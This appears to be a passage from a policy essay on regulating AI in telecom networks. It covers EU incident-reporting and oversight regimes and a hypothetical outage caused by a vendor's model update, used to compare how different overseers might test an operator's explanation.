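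For a telecom operator, the NIS2 rules are probably more important because they do not depend on how the AI Act classes the system. After a significant incident, the operator must send the authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. The final report must explain the incident by giving its likely root cause, but the operator writes it, and an authority with hundreds of reports to read may not check the cause given.

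DORA's lead overseer is one of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities. If a designated supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, the maximum is €1 million a day. The overseer's recommendations are not binding, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the supplier. These powers to obtain records are strong, but they exist to protect the financial system, so a hospital would benefit only if it depended on the same service as a bank.

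In autumn 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which matters to every operator whose agents run on these models.

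The weakness of this approach is that the companies report on themselves. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups call on the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The intrusions in India support that demand. They came to light only through developers' own reports, and a regulator that relies on such reports cannot know what the developers have left out.

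### Box-ticking, cost, secrets and expertise

Any of these schemes could turn into paperwork. An operator could appoint an officer, hold one committee meeting a year and pay a consultant to fill in the explainability assessment without making the hospital any better off. Standard forms add to this risk. The European Commission plans to turn its template for fundamental rights impact assessments into an automated online tool, which will save time but make it easier to complete an assessment without thinking. Overseers should ask for results that are hard to produce without doing the work, such as the share of planted errors that engineers approved, or replays of decisions the overseers picked. Operators will learn to prepare for these tests, so overseers should change them from time to time.

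Small operators may find all this too expensive. CERT-In's guidelines allow small firms and start-ups a simpler assessment, but only for lower-risk systems. That limit seems fair, because a hospital needs its connection just as much when its operator is small. Sharing the testing would help more. Suppose a thorough test of a vendor's filter costs €100,000, and checking it on one operator's own traffic costs another €5,000. An operator working alone would pay €105,000. If forty operators split the cost of the main test, each would pay €7,500, including the check on its own traffic.

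Operators also have good reason to worry about confidentiality. The file on a disputed block may contain network routes, thresholds and customers' traffic records, and if four bodies each hold a copy, an attacker could steal it from any of them. The overseer can reduce this risk by examining the records at the operator's premises and taking away only her results and the fingerprints of the files. Customers can receive a shorter account, and if they dispute it, an authority or court can examine the rest in confidence, as the Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Outsiders cannot check what is missing from such an account, so the overseer should tell them what kind of information she withheld and why.

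The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. Regulators compete for specialists with the companies they regulate, and a regulator that cannot test a model has to rely on the vendor's account of how it works. India's AI Safety Institute does research, drafts standards and carries out safety tests, according to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). TRAI could borrow the institute's staff for difficult cases, which would be cheaper than hiring its own specialists for every question. Many questions do not need specialists. For example, an ordinary inspector can establish how long an engineer had to read a change before approving it.

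### One disputed outage

Suppose TRAI's draft is in force as written. An operator uses a vendor's AI system to spread traffic across its links. At 02:10 the system moves traffic off a healthy link, the other link overloads, and a district with two hospitals loses its connection for three hours. The operator explains that a sensor stopped working, so the system classified the link as congested and moved the traffic as designed. One of the hospitals doubts this because its connection also dropped twice the week before.

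The explanation is only partly true. The sensor did stop working, but the vendor had updated the system eleven days earlier. Since that update, the system has treated any missing reading as a sign that the link is full. The previous version would have ignored the missing reading.

The operator's committee is the first to receive the explanation. If it orders a new sensor and closes the case, it has recorded the explanation without testing it. It could test the explanation in an afternoon by replaying the stored inputs on the system versions from before and after the update, and would find that only the updated version moves the traffic. But the committee would then have to ask who allowed the update without a proper assessment, and that person might be the officer who chairs the committee.

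A certifier might not hear of the outage for months. It would already have checked that the operator had a procedure for testing updates, and it might ask about the incident when the certificate came up for renewal, when the explanation would be one of many documents to review.

TRAI would receive a report if the operator rated the outage as critical or high. The operator would attribute it to a sensor failure, and an official reading the report would have no reason to object. TRAI would test the explanation only if someone there compared the report with the hospital's complaint, asked about the earlier interruptions and insisted on a replay.

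The draft does not seem to provide for an independent investigator. Such an investigator would secure the logs and both versions of the system on the first day, and question both the vendor's and the operator's engineers. She could not fine anyone, but she could publish details of the fault so that other operators could fix it before their own sensors failed.

If the hospital sued, the operator and the vendor would probably blame each other, and each would have a reason to look for flaws in the other's explanation. The lawsuit could therefore test the explanation more rigorously than any other review. But that might happen two years later, after the operator had deleted the logs, and if the parties settled, the public might never learn the cause.

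A sector regulator is probably the best body to make sure somebody tests the explanation in time, because it can act without waiting for a lawsuit and has authority over every operator in the sector. It would need the power to make operators and vendors preserve models and records from the day of an outage, to choose which decisions they replay, and to run the vendor's model itself or send experts to do it. It should also be able to punish a misleading explanation even if the outage broke no rule. When a hospital disputes an explanation, the regulator should have to investigate, since in this case only the hospital had a reason to doubt what the operator said.
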